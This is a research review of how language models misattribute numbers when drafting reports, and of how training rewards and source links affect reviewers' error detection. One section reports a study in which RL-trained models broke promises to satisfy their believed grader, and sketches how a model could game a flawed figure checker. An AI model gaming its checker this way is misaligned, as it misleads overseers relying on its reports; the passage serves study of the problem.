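Language models read text in tokens, and many split a long number into tokens of up to three digits. According to *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator built into a model, Llama 3.1 8B groups the digits from the left. It splits 5410000 into 541, 000 and 0, and 54100000 into 541, 000 and 00. Both numbers start with the same two tokens, although the second is ten times larger, so the value of 541 depends on the number's length.

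Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested how digit splitting affects arithmetic in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models calculated much more accurately when commas, as in 5,410,000, forced the groups of digits to start from the right. This is good evidence about arithmetic but weak evidence about copying. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested rarely miscopied a number, so digit splitting probably explains few of the errors in current drafts.

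Models are less accurate with larger tables. *MMTU* (2025) tested whether models could retrieve a simple fact planted in one cell of a real table, and accuracy quickly fell below 50% beyond about 25 columns. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), three older models became steadily less accurate as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, even though all of these tables fitted within the models' input limits. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) also found that accuracy declined with length, and every type of system it compared struggled with tables of more than 20 columns.

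Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, measured how often models' answers cited a wrong cell or left out a cell they needed. On one set of table questions, the rate ranged from 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything lowered its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. After a first mistake, models often reused the wrong value instead of going back to the table. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses still reached the right final answer, so checking only final answers would miss them. But their wrong intermediate values may well appear in a drafted report.

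### Remembered values

A model may have seen a company's real figures during training, and could write those instead of the ones in the source. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered figures from company filings and asked models questions about them. The models followed the altered figures 99.7% of the time, and 99.5% when the original values were included as decoys. But the researchers supplied the exact evidence that contained the answer, so the models didn't have to find it in a long document.

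Results are less reassuring on other kinds of task. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on one type of task when the text contradicted what the model had learned. Models were also more likely to rely on their own knowledge when the text seemed implausible, which fits the earlier example of a model "correcting" an altered drug dosage. Memory is therefore a bigger risk with a surprising number than with an ordinary revenue figure.

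### Units, columns and labels

Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked ten small models for figures from company filings and required each answer to quote the line containing the number. Software checked that the quote was genuine and contained the number. The ten models together gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were about the wrong item.

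In one case, Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. The line in the filing read "(1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", and the model answered −2,874 when the correct column held 3,145. The quoted line was accurate but didn't include the column headings.

The model made most of its unit errors with the unit stated on the page, so filings that state it on a different page are not the main cause. When Nandula excluded the 30 questions whose page did not state units, the share of scale and unit errors fell only from 57% to 54%.

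A vague label can lead a model to misidentify a figure. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked three models about Indian investment funds. The models got 7 of 126 answers wrong when the data included every candidate figure, clearly labelled, but 96 of 126 wrong when it included only a vaguely labelled figure that wasn't the one requested. For example, GPT-4.1 was given a field called "growth" containing 84,955, which was a change in assets. When asked for the net inflow, it reported that figure, nearly three times the true value of 29,329.

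Yadav and colleagues then gave three small models the same single figures with names describing what they measured. Mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the figure belonged to something clearly different, such as another company. They fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72 when the figure was closely related to the requested quantity, such as asset change instead of net inflow. The models seem to have based the label on the wording of the request. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave only 38 wrong answers out of 126 in the original test and usually pointed out the gap or asked a question.

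### Arithmetic written out in prose

Calculation errors are the easiest kind to prevent, because ordinary code can do the arithmetic. Rajpurohit and colleagues gave financial calculations to Mistral-7B, and it got only 29% right. For instance, it turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%. Ministral 3 8B, a newer model, got 72% right, but dropped the minus sign in every change it got wrong. Even gpt-5 made some errors, while Python made none.

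A calculator can't choose the formula, however. In *FinChain* (2025), the stronger models failed mainly through arithmetic slips and misapplied financial formulas. Code would prevent the slips, but it would still carry out a wrong formula, such as dividing 5.9 by 54.1 to get a growth rate of 10.9%.

### Restoring hidden numbers

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested lookup, units and calculation together in *FAITH*. They took sentences from the annual reports of large US companies, hid one number and its unit, and asked a model to restore them. They gave the model the report's tables, the text introducing each table, and the sentences on either side of the one with the hidden number. To restore the 12.2% in "Revenue rose 12.2% to $54.1 million in 2025", for example, the model would have to find the revenue for both years and calculate the growth rate.

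A number qualified only if it had one right answer, agreed with the rest of the report, and followed from the material given to the model. Three language models checked the last condition, and all three had to agree that it was met. In a pilot study, financial experts accepted 276 of the 287 numbers that all three models had accepted. The scoring rounds the answer and the original number to the precision of the less precise one, so "$54 million" matches "$54.1 million".

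The main test in *FAITH* has 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. These are the error rates for four of the sixteen models:

| Type of reasoning | Numbers | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one cell | 1,606 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 65.3% |
| Comparing one quantity across periods or categories | 635 | 17.4% | 6.0% | 9.6% | 59.1% |
| Combining two quantities | 135 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 46.7% |
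| Combining three or more, or several steps | 10 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| All | 2,406 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 10.8% | 63.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors increase with the complexity of the reasoning. The table supports this for GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Llama did better on the simpler calculations than on lookups. The fourth row has only ten numbers, so a single answer changes a rate by ten percentage points. The pattern is clearer in the pilot set, where experts classified the reasoning and GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 6.1% on lookups to 12.1% on comparisons and 27.3% on combinations of two quantities.

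Models often found the right digits but got the scale wrong, writing, say, "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting this error alone would have raised Llama's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

In the hardest cases, the models had to work out a number that no table stated. One sentence described a fund that bought 90% of a venture, which in turn bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The hidden number was the $20.2 million the fund had paid for its share. A table showed that a mortgage covered much of the price. Gemini used the table to estimate the debt at just under $40 million, subtracted that from the price, and took 90% of the remainder. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied correctly but left out the debt, so they took 90% of the full price and answered $55.9 million.

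These rates probably understate the difficulty of the task, because the test leaves out numbers on which the three selecting models disagreed. Those three models, shown in the first three columns above, also took the test. All the models are now more than a year old. In Nandula's November 2026 test, small models still did much worse outside the main financial statements. They were right on 79.2% of current-period figures from those statements, but only 46.0% of figures about business segments and 41.4% of figures in prose.

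### Fine-tuning on cited text

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. To teach citation, researchers collect documents and questions, obtain answers that cite numbered sentences in the documents, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. *LongCite* (2024) describes a set of about 45,000 such examples that existing language models produced. The researchers used it to train two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

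The 8-billion-parameter model, LongCite-8B, scored 72.0 on citation F1, which combines citation recall and precision. The standard version of the Llama model it was built on scored 19.7 when prompted with an example, and GPT-4o scored 65.6. But this training uses only good answers, so the model never gets direct feedback that $48.2 million is wrong for 2025.

Fine-tuning on financial text without that attention to sources can make a model more likely to invent figures. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 examples of financial writing and then had it summarize 240 passages. The share of summaries flagged for invented amounts of money rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. After further training on financial questions and calculations, the share reached 90.8%, and half of the summaries included "USD 1011 million", whatever the passage was about.

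The amount of training doesn't explain the increase. A version trained on the same total number of examples, all financial writing, had a rate of 64.6%, though its repetitive output left less room for invented amounts. In a separate test, calculation training improved the model's arithmetic, so learning to calculate and learning when to leave a number out appear to be different skills. The study used one small, old model and a pattern-matching detector that sometimes flagged genuine amounts, so its percentages don't apply to current assistants. The findings are still a good reason for a company to test its own fine-tuned model before using it for reports.

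### Preference pairs with one wrong figure

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same request and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. If the two differ in only one figure, the comparison concentrates on that figure:

- Preferred: "Revenue rose 12.2% to $54.1 million in 2025."
- Rejected, with random digits: "Revenue rose 12.2% to $57.9 million in 2025."
- Rejected, with the wrong year's figure: "Revenue rose 12.2% to $48.2 million in 2025."

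Changing digits at random is an easy way to make wrong solutions, and training a model to reject them can improve its arithmetic. *PORT* (2024) corrupted digits in worked solutions and trained an 11-billion-parameter model to prefer the originals. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose by a relative 7.77%. But the test had no source document, so it measured reasoning, not faithfulness to a text.

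For drafts, the wrong year's figure is probably the better choice of artificial error, because misattribution is the more common mistake. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found that training on artificial errors can make a model worse. When they created bad examples by moving citations at random, the trained model's citation F1 on one dataset fell from 64.1 to 41.6. They suspect that the random errors didn't resemble the model's real ones. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models to compare two accounts of an event, takes its rejected answers from a small model's real mistakes where possible. If there is no suitable mistake, the researchers make one, using a plausible but wrong passage from the same pair of texts.

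The main SelfCite method produces its own pairs. For each statement, the model generates ten alternative sets of citations. Let *r* be the statement, *E* the cited sentences and *C* the whole document. The score of a set is

log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to writing that statement. The score is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and the rest of the document doesn't. Chuang and colleagues paired the best-scoring citations with the originals and trained LongCite-8B on pairs from 2,000 documents. Citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the model also chose among ten candidates while writing.

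The statements in each pair are identical, so this method can improve citations but gives no signal about wrong figures. If a model writes "$48.2 million in 2025" and cites the revenue table, the score may be high even if the figure is wrong.

Preference training also teaches models accidental differences in length between better and worse answers. The better citations in SelfCite were slightly longer, and until the researchers balanced the lengths, the model simply cited more text. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out doubtful statements, and in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on them produced much shorter answers. The researchers fixed this by using only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

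### Rewarding supported claims

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each one.
4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

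The effect of training depends on what the reward measures. Yang and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training that rewarded right answers to table questions. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 76.1%, but the share of responses that miscited or omitted table values also rose, from 17.6% to 19.3%. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical reasoning. Rewarding right answers improved correctness but lowered the score for factual support to 2.82, while a reward that included faithfulness raised it to 4.55 and barely changed correctness.

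Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, come closest to rewarding correct figures. A judge model breaks each answer into facts with four parts: entity, metric, value and date. It then checks each fact against the documents. If *E* is the number of wrong facts, the faithfulness reward is

exp(−*η* × min(*E*, *γ*))

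where *η* sets how fast the reward falls and *γ* caps the penalty. A second reward is 1 if the answer contains at least as many facts as the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The total is the average of the two.

After Qwen3-8B was trained on 4,000 examples, its faithfulness score rose from 86.5 to 89.5 out of 100 on a public test of 1,461 questions, and from 90.2 to 93.3 on the paper's own 2,000 questions. GPT-4o scored each answer 100, 60 or 0. Although the training reward included the date, 55% of the remaining errors were missing dates and 28% were wrong dates. The other 17% were numerical, mostly poor rounding.

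Other systems reward the link to the source more directly. *GenProve* (2026) requires a label on each link for whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from the source, and bases part of the reward on matching the links in a reference answer. A computed figure would presumably count as an inference. *REFACT* (2026) uses a reward that takes citations into account for documents of up to 128,000 tokens. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards cited evidence only if the final answer is right. That rule suits a question with one answer better than a report with many figures.

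Gains in faithfulness can be small even when the reward targets it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) scores each step of a small model's reasoning. Training on 8,000 examples produced accuracy 7.29% higher than the best competing method, but faithfulness only 1.73% higher.

LongCite, SelfCite and Yin and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for figures before and after training. Yin and colleagues classify the errors that remained after training, but don't report how many of each kind there were before. The results therefore don't show whether training reduced misattributed figures or mainly fixed other errors. The models were also small, and the gains may not carry over to the strongest assistants, which make fewer mistakes to begin with.

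### A reward for three figures

In the earlier example, the company's revenue rose from $48.2 million to $54.1 million in 2025 while its staff grew from 280 to 310. The model writes four drafts, and the second wrongly gives 280 as the staff count for 2025.

Let *n* be the number of figures in a draft, *c* the number that pass both the value check and the binding check, and *m* the number the draft should contain, which is three here. A value-only reward is the share of figures that pass the value check. Adding the binding check makes the reward *c*/*n*, and multiplying that by a coverage term, *c*/*m*, gives the last column. A draft with no figures has no wrong ones, so it gets the full score under the first two rewards.

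| Draft | Value only | Value and binding | With coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 12.2% to $54.1 million in 2025, and the company ended the year with 310 staff." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Revenue rose 12.2% to $54.1 million in 2025, and the company ended the year with 280 staff." | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| "Revenue rose 12.2% to $54.1 million in 2025." | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Revenue rose substantially in 2025, and the company took on more staff." | 1 | 1 | 0 |

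With the value-only reward, all four drafts are exactly average, so training has nothing to learn from. Rewards like this exist. *EAGER* (2026), a method for extracting events from text, includes a reward for words that appear verbatim in the source, whether or not the model has labelled the event correctly. (Other parts of a reward can test the label.)

The binding check lowers the second draft's reward, but it gives "rose substantially" the same reward as the complete and correct sentence. A model that often gets staff numbers wrong could raise its average reward by never mentioning staff.

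With coverage, the average is 0.53. The first draft is now well above it and the fourth well below. The third is slightly above average, so training would at first make it more likely too. This is reasonable while the alternative is a wrong number. Once most of the model's drafts are complete, the third falls below average and becomes less likely.

The list of required figures matters because a model can satisfy a simple count with other facts. Yin and colleagues' second reward, which counts facts without specifying which ones, did keep answers from shrinking. Qwen3-8B's answers on the public test averaged 13.5 facts with it and 12.0 without it. But a model could drop the staff number, add that revenue was $48.2 million in 2024, and still have three facts. Someone can list the required figures once for a quarterly report, while a one-off summary needs a new list, which should contain only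 figures the source supports.

### When a model learns to please the checker

Every reward in that table assumes that the checker is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) showed that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

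The researchers then put the copies in situations where finishing a task meant breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. On coding tasks, later versions were also generally more likely to side with the grader over users or developers.

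The experiment suggests a risk for anyone who trains a model against a flawed figure checker, although it didn't involve figures in reports. Suppose the checker accepts any number that appears somewhere in the cited table. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour drafts that exploit this, even if the model had no concept of a checker. A model that has learned to work out what its grader accepts might go further and raise its reward without improving its drafts, by citing larger tables or by spelling out amounts in words, which the checker can't read.

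A milder version of this can happen without training. Nandula told models which check their answer had failed and let them try again. Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed every check, and it significantly increased that number for four models. Of 177 answers that Microsoft's Phi-4 retried, 16 became wrong answers that passed, because a model can get a wrong value past the checks by finding a line that contains it.

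A model trained with an automatic checker may learn to satisfy the checker instead of following the source. Adding more training examples may not fix this, because the two behaviors differ only where the checker is wrong. A team that trains this way therefore needs a separate test set, with number-to-source links that people have verified and errors that the checker is known to miss.

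## Do links from figures to sources help reviewers find errors?

Links from figures to their sources make reviewers faster, but there is little evidence that they help reviewers find more wrong figures. In a 2023 experiment with misattributed figures, readers found no more errors with links than without them. Two later studies had better results, but in one, readers were asked about the passages that were wrong, and in the other, the wrong figures were marked in red.

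Misattributed figures remain in drafts despite checking software and training, so a person still has to look for them. A provenance display shows readers the source of a figure, for example when they hover over it. Researchers can test such a display by planting errors in a document and comparing how many of them readers find with and without the display.

### Links that lead to a real number

The 2023 experiment tested SymGen, the system in which a model writes field names and a program fills in the numbers. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online and gave each four summaries of basketball games, two with links and two without, alongside the tables of statistics they were based on. Participants had to decide whether each summary agreed with its table, and they earned a bonus for every correct answer.

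To plant the errors, the researchers took five summaries they had checked by hand and made three faulty versions of each. In each version, they replaced one randomly chosen reference with a reference to a different field whose value was within 2 of the original. For example, one player in the dataset had 9 points and 7 rebounds, so a swap could change his points in a summary from 9 to 7. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. The statistics for a single game fill about 644 fields on average.

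When a participant hovered over a linked number, a tooltip described the field it came from and the table highlighted the entry. The researchers wrote the descriptions by hand to make them readable. A practice round showed participants how a tooltip could expose a swap.

Participants were equally likely to find the errors with or without links. But they were about 20% faster with links, and they felt slightly more confident:

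| Average result | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 2.50 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| Confidence in the answer (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.14 |

In a survey afterwards, 83% agreed that links made the task easier and 72% agreed that links made them more confident.

All the planted errors were misattributed figures, so every link led to a real number. If the summary says that the player scored 7 points, hovering over the 7 highlights a 7 in the table, and only the description shows that it counts rebounds. A participant without links has to look up the player's points, and finding a 9 there exposes the error. Links let participants skip that search, which would explain why they didn't improve detection, but the researchers recorded only answers, times and ratings, which can't confirm it. MIT News' *Making it easier to verify an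 AI model's responses* (2024) mentions the same weakness, warning that a model could cite the wrong variable and the person checking might not notice.

The experiment was also fairly small. Sixty people each judged four summaries, giving 240 judgments, of which about 60 in each condition were of faulty summaries. Assuming for illustration that participants found around 70% of the errors, the margin of error on the difference between the conditions would be about 16 percentage points. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Its age matters less than it would for a test of a model, because it measured how people read.

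The time saved can still help reviewers find more errors. At these speeds, a reviewer checks about 30 summaries an hour with links and 24 without. If the detection rate is the same, a reviewer with more drafts than they can check will find about a quarter more errors per hour, as long as they spend the saved time checking more drafts.

### Links that lead to the relevant passage

Links seemed to help much more when Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested them on summaries of medical notes in *Traceable Text*. They recruited 21 people, mostly from a council of patients and their families, and analysed results from the 20 who finished. Participants saw each summary beside the doctor's note it came from. With links switched on, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note.

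Each participant answered four questions about summaries in which GPT-4 had made real errors, two with links and two without. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant selected all the right options and no wrong ones. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. Participants then answered four similar questions about summaries that doctors had checked and corrected.

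| Correct answers | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with errors | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Corrected summaries | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

The difference on the faulty summaries is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference on the corrected ones could be. Links also cut the average time spent on a question about a faulty summary from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. Participants' confidence didn't differ significantly between the two conditions, so those without links generally didn't realise how often they were wrong.

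These links work differently from SymGen's. GPT-4 wrote the summary first, then matched each claim to a passage in the note on the same subject. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that the doctor had requested tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure. The link led to the note's entry on hypertension, which described the condition as stable. A claim with no basis in the note might have no link, which is also a useful clue.

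The difference is easy to see with the sentence "Revenue was $48.2 million in 2025", where 48.2 is really the figure for 2024:

| Type of link | Where it leads | What conflicts with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| To the field the model used | revenue for 2024: 48.2 | the year |
| To the passage on the same subject | revenue for 2025: 54.1 | the number |

Reviewers can probably spot two conflicting numbers more easily than a matching number with the wrong year beside it. But linking a figure to its source by subject won't always show them a conflict. If the source says that revenue grew to $54.1 million from $48.2 million, the reviewer sees both numbers and still has to work out which one belongs to 2025.

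Software can also make mistakes when it adds links afterwards. Doctors reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 with slight differences in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links came from errors in the summary itself, so some may still have led readers to the evidence against a claim. Others covered only part of the relevant text, such as one of two sentences. For a growth rate, such a link could show the reader only one of the two years.

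### What the questions told readers

Kambhamettu and colleagues measured whether people answered questions correctly, so the rise from 12.5% to 70% isn't an increase in the share of errors that readers found. Someone could follow a link, answer from the doctor's note, and never notice that the summary was wrong. That's still a good outcome for a patient who wants to know what the doctor said, but a reviewer who has to correct the summary also needs to notice the error.

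Readers also learned from the questions where to look. Kambhamettu and colleagues designed the questions so that answering correctly required noticing and resolving a disagreement between the summary and the note. A reviewer checking a 100-figure draft has no question pointing to the wrong figure. SymGen's participants knew a summary might contain an error but had no hint about which number to check.

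Without such questions, many readers would probably leave some links unopened. Kambhamettu and colleagues counted six participants who read the summary first and went to the note for details, and only three of those six opened every link. Another five started with the note and used the links to clarify it. These are reasonable ways to read one's own medical notes, but a reviewer who worked like this could easily leave a wrong figure unchecked.

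It's also unclear how much the result applies to numbers. The GPT-4 errors included contradictions of the note and claims that went beyond it, but Kambhamettu and colleagues don't report separate results for wrong figures. The blood pressure example involves a test the doctor apparently never requested, which a reader can spot without comparing digits.

### Links with the errors already marked

Law and colleagues tested the reference-table display, which shows the filters and calculations behind a figure, in two experiments. Each had 90 online participants whose work involved data analysis, split into three groups of 30. All three groups rated the same ten claims about visits to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). One group saw only the claims, another also saw Python code and its output, and the third saw a panel with the steps behind each figure.

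All ten claims were correct in the first experiment. In the second, which had new participants, four of the ten were wrong. For the group with the panel, the researchers coloured each wrong claim and the conflicting part of the panel red.

| Average rating | Panel | Code | Claims alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct claims | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Second experiment, correct claims | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
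| Second experiment, wrong claims | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

In the first experiment, the panel raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. This moved participants closer to the truth, since every claim was correct, but it doesn't show that they checked anything. They may have trusted the claims just because they came with evidence. Code had almost the same effect, even though 17 of the 30 people in that group had little or no coding experience.

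Two of the four wrong claims in the second experiment misstated a result. One was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the real ratio was 1,844. The other two claims were wrong because of a missing filter. One of these, a binding error in scope, was that email brought in 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70, when the 45% was for all ages.

People who saw only the claims could not tell which were wrong. They rated the wrong ones 1.63 on average, slightly higher than the correct ones. With the panel, the average for wrong claims fell to −2.17, so participants clearly recognised that something was wrong. But no group saw the wrong claims with an unmarked panel, so the red marks could account for the whole improvement, and we can't tell from the experiment how readers would have done with links alone.

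The marks also covered all four wrong claims and none of the correct ones, whereas real checking software misses some wrong figures and flags many correct ones. The experiment shows that readers respond to accurate warnings, but a working system would have to produce them.

The researchers also showed participants the panel already open, with a picture of a cursor pointing at the claim. In an ordinary document, a reader has to decide to hover over a figure, and may not bother if it looks plausible.

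### What readers did with unmarked evidence

The group that saw code gives some idea of what happens when readers have the evidence but no marks. Their average rating for wrong claims was 0.03, compared with 1.63 for people who saw the claims alone. So unmarked evidence made people more doubtful, even though 16 of the 30 people in this group had little or no coding experience.

An average near zero could mean that participants were unsure about all four wrong claims. It could also mean that they rejected the two with a misstated result and accepted the two with a missing filter, since those ratings would roughly cancel out. Law and colleagues give one average for all four claims, so we can't tell which happened.

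The two types of error look different in the output. A reader can compare "over 2,000" with 1,844 and see a mismatch. When the filter is missing, 45% appears in both the output and the claim, so the reader has to notice that no step selected people aged 45 to 70. One participant in the code group wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs", which would be true of a claim with a missing filter.

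Seeing the errors also affected how people judged the chatbot as a whole. On the same −3 to 3 scale, the group with the panel rated the chatbot's reliability at 0.77, while the group with code rated it at 1.80. The higher rating is hard to justify, because both groups had seen a chatbot get four claims out of ten wrong. These ratings are opinions rather than decisions, and Law and colleagues point out that someone who doubts a claim may still not know how to correct it.

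### Experienced reviewers

None of these experiments asked auditors, financial analysts or doctors to find planted numerical errors. Law and colleagues came closest, since 31 of the 90 people in their second experiment described themselves as advanced or expert in data analysis. But participants rated claims about an unfamiliar online shop, and the researchers compared types of explanation, not levels of expertise. In 2024 the SymGen team planned to test their system with physicians reading AI-generated clinical summaries, according to MIT News.

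Some evidence comes from people who do systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies. They extract the data from each study into a form. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) tested software that links each extracted item to its place in the original article. According to the conference summary *Data Abstraction Assistant (DAA)*, the first reviewer flags the place, and a second reviewer can click the flag to go straight there.

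The trial had 26 pairs of reviewers, and each pair extracted data from six articles, two by each method:

| Method | Share of items with errors |
|---|---|
| One person extracts with links, the other verifies | 17% |
| One person extracts without links, the other verifies | 16% |
| Both extract separately, then resolve differences | 15% |

The difference between working with and without links could be due to chance, and links didn't produce a large improvement. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, an earlier report on the trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, gives a median of 121 items per article. At the 17% rate, about 20 items in a typical form would still have been wrong or missing after a second person verified it.

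Part of the reason may be that an error could be an omission as well as a wrong entry. A link can help someone check an item in the form, but it can't show them one that nobody extracted. Similarly, links in a draft can't show a reviewer an important figure that the draft leaves out.

Working with links took 20 minutes longer per article (plausible range 1 to 40 minutes), whereas the other studies found time savings. However, this total included the work of the first person, who had to place the flags. In an AI draft, the software would normally add the links. The trial is also only indirect evidence about AI drafts, because it involved ordinary human mistakes rather than planted or AI-generated ones.

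Doctors seem to like links. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 doctors and medical trainees tried an interface that links each sentence of a summary to a patient's notes (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026, *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*). It scored 86 out of 100 for usability. But the researchers didn't measure whether anyone found errors, and clinicians had helped refine the summaries beforehand. Two of the three authors work for Abstractive Health, a company in this field.

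Participants liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or unexpected. That saves time, but a misattributed figure is often neither surprising nor obviously important. Few people would click on a number as plausible as Claude's answer for the Prudential group's Broadcom shares.

The software behind this interface links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note, and marks the match as verified if the similarity score is at least 0.70. Two sentences that differ only in a drug dose would probably score well above that. Parambath and colleagues chose the threshold by having clinicians review the quality of matches, but don't report testing it on wrong numbers.

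### Looking at the source and noticing the error

To find a wrong figure in the draft, a reader has to look at its source and notice that the two don't match. If *a* is the chance that the reader looks at the source, and *b* is the chance that they notice the error once they have looked, the chance of finding the error is *a* × *b*.

A link can raise *a*, the share of wrong figures that readers look up, while lowering *b*, the share of those in which they notice the error. Suppose readers without links look up 60% of the wrong figures and notice the error in 90% of those, so they find 54%. With links, they might look up 90% because it's easier, but notice the error in only 60% of those because each link leads to a matching number. They would still find 54%. These numbers are invented, but they show how links could be useful and still leave the detection rate unchanged, as in the SymGen experiment.

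The more successful experiments made people more likely to look at the evidence and more likely to spot the error when they did. In the medical study, the questions gave people a reason to look at the right passage, and the links led to text that contradicted the summary. Law and colleagues showed the evidence automatically and coloured the conflict red, so participants hardly had to look for it.

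Expertise probably matters in both steps. Most people would struggle to find "an abnormal heart sound" in a doctor's note that describes it as "II/VI SEM at apex radiating to axilla". A link shows them where it is. An accountant already knows where to find revenue in an annual report, so a link only saves a little time.

Experts should have a bigger advantage in noticing what is wrong. When Claude gave ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within one year as its current debt, a link would have led to a real line with the same digits and a similar name. An accountant could see that the line leaves out other short-term borrowing, while a general reader might accept it as current debt. So experts may gain more from this kind of link than SymGen's participants did, but none of these studies tested that.

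Links may also help reviewers less when errors are rare. About half the SymGen summaries contained an error, and so did four of the ten claims in Law and colleagues' second experiment. In a good AI draft of ordinary financial statements, fewer than one number in fifty may be misattributed. A reviewer who opens 40 links and finds nothing wrong has less reason to open the next one, and may read the source less carefully.

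One possible improvement is to show both where the figure came from and where the draft's description points. For "Revenue was $48.2 million in 2025", the reviewer would see 48.2 under 2024 and 54.1 under 2025, and wouldn't have to work out the mismatch from a column heading. However, the software would have to interpret the sentence correctly, and automatic checkers make many of their mistakes at that step.

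A better experiment would give professional reviewers drafts with planted misattributed figures and divide them into four groups: no help, links only, red marks only, and both. The marks would need to miss some errors, as real software does. Showing reliably that links raise detection from 60% to 75% would take about 150 planted errors in each group, compared with about 60 faulty summaries per condition in the SymGen study. It would take more if reviewers varied widely in skill, because several errors judged by one person give less information than the same number judged by different people.

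## When does supporting material lead reviewers to accept wrong answers?

Supporting material is most likely to mislead reviewers when it argues for an answer instead of giving them evidence to judge. In one experiment, people who read an AI's explanation of each answer caught about two in five of the wrong answers, while people who read the original article caught about three in four. Accepting wrong AI output when checking would have exposed the error is called over-acceptance.

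The experiments mostly used short answers to questions rather than figures in a draft, so they are better evidence about how people read supporting material than about how many wrong figures a reviewer would miss.

### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, recruited 162 members of the US public to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as where the study took place and what it found. The researchers made an average of 30% of the answers wrong by swapping in false ones from a model they had asked for "plausible but incorrect answers".

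Each participant saw one kind of supporting material: the full article, the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked closest to the answer, or a language model's explanation of the answer. Participants who saw the explanation couldn't see the article.

| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
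| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. If *c* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *d* is the share of wrong answers they caught, then

correct judgments = 0.7*c* + 0.3*d*

answers accepted = 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

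Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *d* = (correct judgments − answers accepted + 0.3) / 0.6. The results are approximate because the share of wrong answers may not have been exactly 30% in every group.

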